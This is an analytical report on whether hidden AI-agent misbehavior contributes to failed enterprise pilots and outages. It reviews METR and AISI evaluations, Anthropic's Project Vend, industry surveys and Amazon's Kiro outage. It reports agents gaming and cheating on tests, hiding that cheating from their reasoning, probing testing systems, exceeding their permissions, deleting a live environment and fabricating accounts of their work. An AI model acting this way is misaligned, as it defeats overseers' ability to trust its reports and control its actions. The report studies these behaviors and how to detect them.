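METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that other models had also hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in some of the apparently successful runs on METR's longest tasks. According to the report, agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the work or to appear to have finished it. METR was not aware of any agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. These conclusions draw on incidents collected from companies and public reports as well as on METR's own tests.

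METR needs access from the companies it examines. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) covers models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the report, each company could withdraw silently or redact its own information. METR left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solid nor very relevant. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. These arrangements seem more likely to remove evidence of bad conduct than to add it.

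AISI tested agents that had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. The rules allowed them to hack only certain targets, using certain methods. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that the model takes as a shortcut to its goal. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that all five models tested cheated at least some of the time, though nobody prompted them to. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems other than the target, including the one the model was running on.

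AISI used a language model to search the transcripts and tested it against cases that people had identified. AISI treats the rates it found as minimums because the search may miss some attempts. When asked, the models being tested didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said the action was permitted, which AISI thinks may be a genuine misunderstanding. The reasoning text often didn't mention the cheating at all, so anyone reviewing a pilot should read the tool calls even if the reasoning looks innocent.

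In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

Few companies ask an agent to hack anything, but many will accidentally give one an impossible task because a file is missing, a permission never arrives, or the deadline is too short. A performance target that the agent can't meet honestly can create the same pressure. Such pressure doesn't always lead agents to hide what they did. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Kimi K3 usually told the team about the conflict when it cheated on the faulty coding test.

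### A shop with its accounts and messages on view

Companies seldom publish both the finances of an agent's trial and what the agent wrote during it. Anthropic did so in *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. For about a month, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers and talked to customers on the office chat system, while people did the physical work.

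The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The worst loss came from a batch of metal cubes, which the agent bought because customers were interested and then sold for less than it had paid. A finance team looking only at the accounts would have seen heavy discounts, free items and goods sold below cost, recorded the problem as "poor pricing" and closed the shop.

The published messages mostly support that verdict. Customers talked the agent into giving them discount codes. It also gave employees a discount, even though nearly all its customers were employees. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to the discounts but resumed them within days. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, and the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. Ignoring such a profitable sale is better evidence of incompetence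 than of a secret goal, though an agent secretly pursuing some other goal might also have lost money.

The messages also include conduct that financial accounts would not reveal. For a time, the agent told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It reported a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. Its notes later described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened.

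These statements are deception if any mismatch between an agent's account and its record counts, but they read more like confusion than an attempt to mislead anyone. They also explain little of the loss, most of which came from the discounts and the cubes, though the invented payment account could have lost the shop some sales. "Poor pricing" would therefore have been a good explanation of this trial's financial result but an incomplete description of the agent's conduct.

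In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 ran the business with better tools for tracking stock and customers, and another agent served as chief executive. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic largely credited procedures, such as having the agent check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The chief executive helped less because it approved most requests for lenient treatment of customers.

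During this more successful period, the agents were ready to agree to a contract that fixed the price of onions in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. The shop agent also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. This was probably overreach, since hiring guards is well outside the job of stocking a shop, but it caused no harm. A reviewer who saw only the accounts would have seen the finances improve.

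Project Vend was a single, unusual shop, and many of its customers enjoyed trying to trick the agent. Anthropic also chose which messages to publish. Still, the project shows that a trial can have misbehavior in its transcripts and fail for other reasons.

### From a test to a company pilot

Many of the pilots that companies have stopped used models that are now old, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, GPT-5.4 solved 9% of tasks when it had to decide whether to ask for help, and the later GPT-5.5 solved 29%. This better judgment should reduce honest errors. But the model with the highest rate of cheating METR detected was released after GPT-5.5. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

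The newest models may be better behaved. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. METR had warned in June that a sharp drop in visible misconduct could also mean that models had learned to evade detection. In either case, a reviewer can learn little from these findings about how an agent behaved in a 2025 pilot, and needs that agent's transcripts or at least a test of the same model.

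The tests also differ from office work in ways that affect the numbers. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if their reference models almost always failed it without help, so the failure rate is high by design. A company's agent will spend most of its time on easier requests. An employee may also read its drafts, as one did at the furniture company, and could catch some of the misconduct that a test would record.

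The missing information in these tests is realistic, however. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents, and in 56 the opening instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred about half of the useful additions from the project. Failures of this sort are probably common in pilots, and most will be honest errors or the result of poor instructions.

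Results from tests designed to provoke misconduct are harder to apply to office work. These tests can show that an agent is able to lie or break a rule, but the researchers have chosen a situation in which it is likely to. For this reason, METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment in its risk assessment. Its own tests and AISI's are more informative because the agents cheated without being told to, though hard software tasks and hacking exercises offer more opportunities to cheat than handling a complaints inbox does.

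Trinh and colleagues call silent, confident errors a key driver of a failure rate above 90% in enterprise agent pilots. But the work they cite for that rate is an assessment of agents in business scenarios, so it can't show why companies stopped their pilots.

Even a perfectly measured rate of misbehavior per task would not be enough to determine what share of pilots have at least one case. Suppose that agents misbehave on 0.8% of all tasks and that each pilot covers 2,000 tasks, so the average pilot contains 16 cases. If every task carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of at least one case in a pilot of *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is almost 100% with these numbers.

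But misbehavior probably clusters, because an agent that finds a way around a target can use it again on the next task. Suppose one pilot in fifty has a badly chosen target that leads its agent to misbehave on 40% of tasks, and the other 49 have no misbehavior. The overall rate is still 0.8%, but the affected pilot has 800 cases, rather than the 16 it would have if cases were spread evenly. Sixteen prematurely closed complaints would rarely turn a profitable pilot into a loss, while 800 easily could. A benchmark's average rate doesn't show how cases are distributed across pilots, so estimating how many pilots failed this way requires transcripts from the pilots themselves.

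## What surveys of failed pilots ask, and how misbehavior becomes a cost

Outsiders learn about failed pilots mostly from surveys, and the managers who answer them often know a pilot mainly through its financial accounts. An agent's misbehavior can therefore go unrecorded when someone adds up the costs, long before a researcher surveys the managers.

### One loss with three possible causes

In another invented example, an agent handles 10,000 support tickets a month and saves $4 of staff time on each. It costs $15,000 a month to run. It also gets 600 of the tickets wrong, and each one costs an average of $50 for employees to repair.

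| | Employees find all 600 bad tickets | Nobody finds them |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved (10,000 × $4) | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of the agent | −$15,000 | −$15,000 |
| Repairs (600 × $50) | −$30,000 | $0 |
| Net result | −$5,000 | +$25,000 |

If employees find all the bad tickets, the ROI is −5,000 / 45,000, or about −11%, and the company stops the pilot.

As long as each of the 600 tickets costs $50 to repair, this calculation gives the same $5,000 loss whatever the agent did wrong. It may have misunderstood the customers (honest error), closed the tickets without solving the problem in order to meet a target for closing times (specification gaming), or issued refunds that only a supervisor was allowed to approve (overreach). Accountants sort costs by what the company paid for, so the accounts show all three as something like "rework".

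If nobody finds the bad tickets, the same pilot shows a gain of $25,000 and an ROI of 167%. Each bad ticket that employees find takes $50 off the gain, so the pilot breaks even if they find 500. If they find only 400 of the 600, the company sees a profit of $5,000 and may well use the agent more widely.

An agent that writes "customer confirmed" on unsolved tickets makes them harder to find, which improves the pilot's recorded results for as long as the deception works. A search of failed pilots will therefore miss the most effective deception, which will be in pilots that companies recorded as successes. The cost may still appear elsewhere, for example as lower revenue in the sales department after unauthorized refunds, or as customers who leave a few months later.

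A company could preserve the distinction with little effort by adding two checkboxes to each ticket. Whoever repairs the ticket would record whether the agent's status and comments matched what had happened, and whether the agent had taken a step it wasn't allowed to take. The checkboxes wouldn't establish the cause, but a later reviewer could use them to decide which transcripts to read.

### Checking, restrictions and distrust

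When managers discover bad tickets, their response can cost as much as the repairs. The table below shows three responses at the same invented company. The agent still costs $15,000 a month, and the numbers are chosen so that every response leads to the same loss.

| Response | Staff time saved | Added cost | Net result | Likely reason in the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees spend four minutes checking each ticket, at $45 an hour, and catch every mistake | $40,000 | $30,000 | −$5,000 | Review costs too high |
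| Managers let the agent draft replies but not send them, and it now saves $1 a ticket | $10,000 | $0 | −$5,000 | Too little benefit |
| Employees stop trusting the agent and use it for only 2,500 tickets | $10,000 | $0 | −$5,000 | Low adoption |

The stated reason for a pilot's failure can be two steps removed from the agent's conduct. Suppose the agent issues refunds without approval, and a manager withdraws its access to the payment system. Three months later, the review records that the agent handled too few cases to pay for itself. This is true, but a reader would have no reason to suspect that the unapproved refunds led to it.

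Some companies restrict agents in ways that make them less useful. An announcement from the research and advisory firm Gartner, *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents* (2026), warns that excessive restrictions on simple agents slow delivery and encourage employees to build their own tools without permission. Decision-makers also trust agents less than generative AI. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey commissioned by the software company SAS. Of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, about three-quarters said they trusted generative AI, but only 66% said they trusted agents.

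Each of these losses could also happen with a well-behaved agent. A bank may require a person to check every message to a customer, whoever drafted it. Employees may avoid a new tool because they dislike it or fear for their jobs. An entry such as "low adoption" is a reason to investigate what led to it, but the investigation will often find nothing unusual.

### The MIT report and its 95%

The best-known statistic about AI pilots is that 95% of them fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), published in July by Project NANDA, an MIT group that develops technology for agents to work together. The report is based on a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviews with representatives of 52 organizations, and survey responses from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

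Some coverage of the report gives different sample sizes. Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), the Fortune story that made the report famous, mentions 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees. A second Fortune story (2025), published a day later, gives 52 organizations and 153 leaders, which matches the report.

Challapally and colleagues use the 95% figure in several senses. In different places, they write that "95% of organizations are getting zero return", that 5% of integrated pilots are extracting millions in value, and that enterprise AI solutions have a 95% failure rate. The failure rate is based on data about AI tools for specific tasks, not general chatbots. Of the organizations studied, 60% had evaluated such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully put one into use.

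So 80% of the organizations did not run a pilot of this kind. The podcast host Rob Wiblin points out that among the 20% that did, a quarter succeeded. He thinks the 5% probably represents two or three of the 52 organizations. If it was three, and the organizations had been a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 16%.

The definition of success was also demanding, since users or executives had to have described a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) notes that this can make a modest return look like none. Challapally and colleagues call the figures "directionally accurate" and say that definitions of success may differ between organizations.

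For the question of misbehavior, the list of causes matters more than the 95%. Challapally and colleagues asked executive sponsors and frontline users to rate how often they met common barriers, on a scale from 1 to 10. The published results cover five:

- unwillingness to adopt new tools
- concerns about the quality of the model's output
- poor user experience
- lack of executive sponsorship
- difficult change management

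None of these is about what a system did without permission or whether it reported its work truthfully. Someone whose agent had closed tickets early would probably have given a high rating to the complaint about output quality, which came second overall. Someone whose colleagues no longer trusted the agent might have chosen unwillingness to adopt new tools, which came first. The report's other list of complaints, about using AI in core work, is also about ability: systems don't learn from feedback, need too much context, are hard to customize and break in unusual cases.

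Another reason not to read much into the absence of misbehavior is that most of these tools were probably not agents. Challapally and colleagues describe company trials of agents as early experiments and present agents as a remedy for the tools that were failing. In one of their examples, a law firm spent $50,000 on contract analysis software, but a lawyer there found its summaries rigid and went back to ChatGPT. Such software could produce a bad summary, but it had little opportunity to exceed its authority.

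Wiblin criticizes the report's recommendation of agents, saying that all four people behind it were developing or selling agent technology and did not disclose the conflict of interest. That conflict gave them little incentive to ask whether agents misbehave.

### Gartner's forecasts and findings

Gartner publishes both predictions and survey results, and news stories sometimes treat them alike. Gartner (2025) predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. That deadline is still a year away.

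The announcement also includes a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees. The poll covered investment in agents, so it is not evidence of cancellations. Among respondents, 19% said their organization had invested significantly, 42% conservatively, and 8% not at all, while 31% were waiting or unsure.

In July 2024, before most company agents existed, Gartner (2024) predicted that organizations would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept by the end of 2025. It gave the same three reasons as the later forecast, plus poor data quality. "Inadequate risk controls" could cover both misbehavior and a missing privacy policy. Gartner's analyst Anushree Verma also said that current models lacked the maturity to "follow nuanced instructions over time". That description fits both an agent that loses track of a limit on its authority and one that disregards the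 limit, and only the transcript could show which had happened.

In November and December 2025, Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 leaders in infrastructure and operations, the people who keep a company's computer systems running. They reported that 28% of AI uses in their area fully succeeded and met expectations for ROI, while 20% failed outright.

Some 57% of the leaders had at least one failure, and many of them said they had expected too much, too fast. Among those with setbacks, 38% cited persistent skills gaps, and 38% said poor or limited data directly caused failure. These are respondents' own explanations, and Gartner mentions none about an agent's conduct.

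The failures were most common in automatic repair of technical faults, "self-healing" infrastructure, and workflows that agents managed within and between systems. The successes were concentrated in IT service management and cloud operations. Gartner attributes the failures to leaders who expected more than AI could reliably deliver in complex, unpredictable operations, which fits the fact that systems failed most at the hardest work. That work also gave them the most freedom to change things, so hidden misbehavior could also explain the pattern.

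In May 2026, Gartner made a prediction closer to the hypothesis. It said that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they discover only after incidents in production. Demoting an agent here means giving it less autonomy, for example by requiring a person to approve every action.

Unlike the earlier forecast, this one connects the withdrawal of an agent to an incident. But it is still a prediction, and it concerns agents in everyday use, which are already past the pilot stage. The term "governance gap" also attributes the cause to the company. That may be the most useful description for managers, who can change the company's rules more easily than the model's behavior. But a later researcher counting "governance failures" couldn't separate cases where an agent ignored its instructions from cases where nobody had instructed it properly.

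### A risk on McKinsey's list

McKinsey's yearly survey does include a risk category that covers agent misbehavior. In May and June 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries. Of these, 37% said AI had made some contribution to their organization's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as a year earlier. Respondents also selected from a list the risks their organization was working to reduce. One option was "unauthorized or unintended action", and organizations with the largest financial gains from AI were much more likely than others to be working to reduce that risk.

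A company can work to reduce a risk it has never experienced, so we can't tell from the 2026 results how many companies had an agent that acted without authority.

*The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) already included unauthorized or unintended action as an answer option, both for the risks that organizations were working to reduce and for the negative consequences they had experienced at least once in the past year. Among the 1,753 respondents whose organizations used AI, 51% reported at least one negative consequence. Nearly a third reported one from inaccuracy, and problems with explainability came second, so unauthorized or unintended action was less common than either. The 2026 report covers only the risks that organizations were trying to reduce, so there is no newer figure for what they experienced.

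Even in response to the 2025 question, respondents could report misbehavior as inaccuracy. If a ticket is marked "resolved" while the problem persists, a respondent could reasonably choose "inaccuracy" without asking how the record came to be wrong. McKinsey also collected answers about returns and bad experiences separately, and didn't ask whether any of those experiences had led to the end of a pilot.

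### Surveys that ask about conduct

Security surveys include more direct questions about what agents did. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit that promotes good security practice, published three such surveys on agents in March and April 2026. A different security company paid for each one and helped write its questions. All three companies sell products for controlling agents.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which the company Zenity commissioned, reports that 53% of organizations said agents exceeded their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes". The survey covered 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. The accompanying press release, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), adds that 8% said agents never did so, and that 47% had experienced a security incident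 involving an agent in the past year.

The 53% and the 8% leave 39% who gave another answer, which could have been "rarely", "often" or "don't know". In the same press release, Zenity's chief executive describes violations as routine for nine in ten organizations. That figure is accurate only if everyone who didn't answer "never" counts as having routine violations.

The word "intended" also matters because an agent usually can't get into a system that software has correctly blocked. Exceeding intended permissions therefore often means using access that someone gave the agent by mistake or without much thought. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) defines a scope violation as an agent going beyond its intended task, authority or access. Its example is a procurement agent that should suggest vendors but emails one of them to request a quote.

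That example could be overreach, but the Cloud Security Alliance's list of common causes begins with two deployment errors: connections that grant too much access and instructions that leave room for interpretation. The list also includes agents that take unapproved steps toward a goal and agents that drift from their original purpose. The Alliance notes that investigators may have to ask whether an agent is misbehaving or doing exactly what someone configured it to do. The 53% includes both cases, and the survey data can't separate them.

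The research firm EMA also surveyed 202 IT and security leaders about the scope of agents' work. According to TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*, 65% reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope, and 29% of those cases had a measurable effect on the business. If that means 29% of the affected organizations, then about 19% of the sample had an agent whose unintended action measurably affected the business. Of the published figures, this one comes closest to linking agents' conduct to cost, but it doesn't show whether anyone stopped a pilot as a result.

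In January 2026, Token Security commissioned the Zenity survey's companion, which covered incidents. In Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 65% of 418 IT and security professionals reported at least one agent-related incident in the past year. The effects included data exposure (61%), operational disruption (43%) and financial losses (35%). Claw Times, citing a trade magazine's account of the survey, also lists unintended actions in business processes (41%).

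An incident can be "related to an agent" even if the agent did nothing wrong, as when a criminal steals an agent's password and copies a customer database. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*, nevertheless presents the agents as the cause. It is also odd that, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, no respondent said their incidents had no material business impact, since most security teams deal with plenty of minor incidents. Perhaps these respondents counted only the serious ones, or the wording of the question encouraged them to name some damage.

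### Whose name is in the log

In the third CSA survey, 68% of respondents couldn't clearly tell an AI agent's actions from a person's, which makes an agent's misbehavior harder to recognize afterward. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports answers from 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. The identity security company Aembit paid for this survey. The 68% figure is also the basis for the headline of the press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

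The result is less dramatic in the full report, where 32% of respondents said they could distinguish the two "very clearly". The other 68% includes people who may be able to do it fairly well. Of all respondents, 69% also agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or the person who started it.

Still, Baron found arrangements that would confuse a reviewer. When asked how agents identify themselves to other software, 43% of organizations reported using a shared service account and 31% reported having agents act under an employee's own identity (respondents could choose more than one answer). If an agent issues a refund through Maria's account, the payment system will record that Maria issued it. A reviewer who sees only that log may reasonably write "user error" and recommend more training.

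The survey also gives some reason to doubt that companies often blame employees for what agents do. Baron asked who is held responsible when an agent takes an unintended action. Security or IT teams came first with 28%, followed by developers with 25% and business or product owners with 18%. Only 6% named the user who had started the agent, and 15% were unsure. A team can take responsibility for a mistake it didn't make, but if companies routinely blamed employees, that 6% would probably be higher.

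### Why the answers range from 8% to 65%

McKinsey's separate survey on trust in AI had very different results from CSA's. *State of AI trust in 2026* surveyed people at about 500 organizations between December 2025 and January 2026. All respondents were responsible for or had expertise in AI governance, risk management or investment. About 8% of organizations reported an AI incident, roughly the same as a year before.

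| Source | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, trust survey | Governance, risk and investment specialists at about 500 organizations | An AI-related incident | About 8% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, with Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Singla and colleagues | 1,753 people at organizations using AI | At least one negative consequence of AI in the past year | 51% |
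| Cloud Security Alliance, with Zenity | The same 445 professionals | Agents exceed intended permissions occasionally or sometimes | 53% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, with Token | 418 IT and security professionals | An incident related to an agent in the past year | 65% |
| EMA, in TechFinitive | 202 IT and security leaders | An agent acted outside its intended scope | 65% |

Sponsorship can't fully explain why the survey results differ, because McKinsey alone produced both 8% and 51%, about half a year apart. Sponsors may still have some effect. A company that sells controls for agents benefits when a survey shows that agents are out of control, and it can influence the result through its choice of questions.

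Wording probably explains much of the difference. Nearly everyone who uses AI has seen it get something wrong, and an inaccurate answer with some unwelcome result counts as a "negative consequence". "Incident" suggests an event that somebody reported, investigated and logged. If an agent reads a folder it isn't permitted to read, that might never be recorded as an incident, but a security engineer who noticed it would truthfully say that agents sometimes exceed their permissions.

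Survey results also depend on who responds. Security engineers see alerts that never reach a risk committee, and they are trained to look for trouble. Governance specialists may hear only about cases that someone considered serious. People who choose to answer a survey about agent security may also work at companies with more agents or more problems.

Because of these influences, the true figure could be higher or lower than reported. The security surveys may exaggerate, but respondents may also have missed cases, since only 16% of those in the Cloud Security Alliance survey with Zenity were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents. The surveys show only that many security staff believe agents at their organizations have done things nobody intended. None of the surveys asked how many of those agents gamed a target, knowingly exceeded their authority or misreported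 their work.

### Perhaps the managers are right

A skeptic can accept all of this and still conclude that failed pilots mostly failed for the reasons managers gave. Those managers saw the pilots firsthand and know whether they had usable data, whether anyone had the skills to connect the agent to an old billing system, and how large the invoices were. The possibility that an agent could also have misbehaved doesn't make those causes less likely.

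The timing also supports the skeptic. Gartner was already citing costs, risk controls and unclear value in 2024, when most company projects involved chatbots and text generators. If agents had introduced an important new cause of failure, managers should have started to complain about it. The old labels may cover the new cause, as "rework" does in the ledger. That possibility is a reason to look at transcripts, but it doesn't show what someone would find there.

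Many of the systems also had little freedom to act. In a mid-2025 survey by Singla and colleagues, 23% of respondents said their organization was scaling an agent system somewhere, and another 39% said theirs was experimenting. No more than 10% were scaling agents in any one business function. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did, while others had relabeled chatbots and older automation. By January 2026, only 13% of organizations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey with Token ran fully autonomous agents, and another 53% allowed autonomy only for low-risk tasks.

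A system that can only draft text can't issue a refund or close a ticket, which rules out much of the overreach that would be expensive enough to make a pilot fail. It can still deceive people by giving a false account of its work.

The ledger also supports the skeptic's view. The pilot with 600 bad tickets loses $5,000, so misbehavior accounts for the whole loss only if it caused at least 100 of them. In the tests by Trinh and colleagues described earlier, at most 6.5% of the failures qualified as misbehavior. At that rate, misbehavior would have caused 39 of the pilot's bad tickets, at a cost of $1,950. Without them, the pilot would still have lost $3,050, and "too many errors" would be a fair summary. The share could be much higher in a pilot where misbehavior clusters, but it would have to reach about one bad ticket in six to change the result.

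Misbehavior doesn't necessarily lead to failure, either. According to Singla and colleagues, the organizations that gained most from AI were more likely than others to report negative consequences. They had also deployed twice as many uses of AI, which gave them more chances to run into trouble.

We can't tell from the surveys whether the skeptic or the hypothesis is right, because no one asked the same person about both the agent's conduct and the failure of a particular pilot. If the 57% of IT leaders with a failed AI project and the 53% of organizations whose agents exceeded their permissions came from the same group of companies, between 10% and 53% of those companies would have had both. Even in a company with both, the agent that exceeded its permissions might be a profitable one in the finance department, while the failed project was a chatbot that nobody used.

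A better survey would ask each manager about the last agent pilot their company stopped. Before asking why the pilot failed, it could ask whether anyone had compared the agent's reports with its logs. A manager who answers "no" may still be right that the pilot cost too much, but can't say whether the agent's conduct was one of the reasons.

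## Outages and deleted data: user error or agent error

Agents that break live systems leave more public evidence than agents in pilots that a company quietly stops, because customers notice, engineers write a review, and reporters look for witnesses. Outsiders can then compare what an agent did with the cause its owners later gave. This comparison can't directly confirm the hypothesis, since an outage isn't a pilot that failed on ROI.

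### Thirteen hours without a cost tool

In mid-December 2025, some customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption had lasted 13 hours and that an agent had triggered it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro then chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which means removing the computing resources behind a service and rebuilding them.

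The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. A senior AWS employee said there had been at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

In a blog post the next day, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It stressed that only one service in one of its 39 regions had gone down and that no customer had asked about it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company also said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and called the outage "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

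The two accounts overlap more than the argument suggests. Amazon called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved, which concedes that they were, and its post doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. GeekWire points out that the original story already included Amazon's "user error, not AI error" defense. Three factual questions remain:

- **Was there a second AWS outage?** The newspaper's sources described one involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon's post called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.
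- **Did Kiro get around a required approval?** Wang and colleagues write that it "bypassed" a two-person sign-off, which would be overreach. In The Decoder's account, the engineers didn't need a sign-off, which would be a deployment error.
- **Did Kiro ask before acting?** Amazon told CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* that Kiro requests authorization by default and that users configure what it may do. That describes the default, and the engineer may have changed it.

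Outsiders can't check whether the user or the agent was at fault, because the newspaper relied on unnamed people and AWS never published its internal review, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes. A transcript would show what the engineer had asked for, whether Kiro had information that customers were using the environment, and whether it considered a less drastic repair. Deleting and rebuilding is a common operation in cloud computing, so Kiro may have exceeded its task or chosen a bad way to do it. No published account says that Kiro misreported what it did.

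### Could any tool have done the same?

Amazon mainly argues that the same issue could occur with any developer tool, with or without AI, or when someone makes a change by hand. This is true of the permissions, because if the role had excluded the deletion, AWS's software would have refused the request no matter who or what sent it. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error but replies that in this case an agent made it.

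A reviewer can test the argument by changing one thing at a time and asking whether the outage would still have happened.

| Change | Would the outage still have happened? |
|---|---|
| The role doesn't allow anyone to delete the environment | No |
| A second engineer has to approve the change | Probably not, if that engineer reads the plan |
| Kiro has to ask before it deletes anything | Only if the engineer says yes |
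| Kiro chooses a repair that leaves the environment running | No |
| A person does the job with the same role | Only if that person also chooses to delete the environment |

On the reported facts, removing either the broad role or Kiro's choice would have prevented the outage. Amazon blamed the role, which is reasonable for a company deciding what to repair, but that doesn't make the agent's involvement a coincidence.

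Amazon is right that the agent's involvement was a coincidence if people with the same permissions make this mistake as often as agents do. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a year using a role that is too broad. If people delete a live system once in 10,000 changes, the company can expect one such outage a year. If agents do so once in 1,000, it can expect ten, nine more than if people had done the work. Correcting the role prevents all ten, so "fix the permissions" is good advice even if agents make the mistake ten times as often.

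Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is the right comparison, but the company didn't publish the rates, and it may have seen no evidence only because nobody has counted the mistakes.

Amazon does sometimes name software as the cause of an outage. In October 2025, a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services, and Engadget notes that the company blamed a bug in its automation software. Amazon could argue that the cases differ because a bug makes software do something its designers didn't intend, while Kiro used permissions it had. But when people make bad decisions with permissions they have, reviewers usually include those decisions in their account.

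"User error" also leaves unclear who the user was, since the engineer who ran Kiro may not have set up the role. After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems that customers use. According to The Decoder, these safeguards fit poorly with Amazon's explanation. They are consistent with a permissions problem, but they suggest that the organization was as much at fault as the engineer, because it had let that engineer act alone.

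### A phrase missing from the final draft

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week. During one of them, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. Amazon said at the time that the cause was "a software code deployment" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*).

Staff preparing a document for the next weekly operations meeting gave a broader explanation, listing "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025 (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The Financial Times, which saw both versions of the document, reported that someone deleted that reference before the meeting. According to Techzine, staff also called "novel GenAI usage" a contributing factor in the briefing because the company hadn't fully established safeguards for it.

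Amazon disputes this impression. It says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon concludes that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems let a user error have a wider impact than it should have.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the company's own description, since the engineer presumably wouldn't have made that mistake if the tool had given good advice, or none. But the AI's part was small. It offered advice and a person acted on it, so the AI didn't overreach. The obvious explanation is that people had left incorrect information on the wiki, and an engineer who read it without any AI could have made the same mistake.

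The size of the losses also gives some support to Amazon's position. NDTV, citing internal documents reported by Business Insider, says Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in a March 2 outage that its AI assistant Q partly triggered. It lost another 6.3 million orders in a March 5 outage, after someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process. If these figures are right, the outage linked to AI accounts for about 2% of the orders lost on the two days.

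The writers may have deleted the reference to AI because the facts didn't support the pattern they had guessed at, which is a normal part of drafting, or because a manager wanted the company's AI program kept out of the discussion. The published accounts don't show which explanation is right. Either way, an employee who reads only the final version won't learn that colleagues once suspected AI, and won't know to check. Even if the phrase had stayed, that employee couldn't have used it to determine whether an agent had misbehaved, because it covered any change made with AI help, good or bad.

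The two sides also disagree about the remedy. Rogelberg cites a report that junior and mid-level engineers would need senior approval for AI-assisted changes, which Amazon denies. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers need two reviewers for changes to about 335 critical systems. If that rule applies regardless of who or what wrote the change, Amazon can truthfully say that it has no new approval rule specifically for AI. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes the reset in those general terms.

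### Three deleted databases

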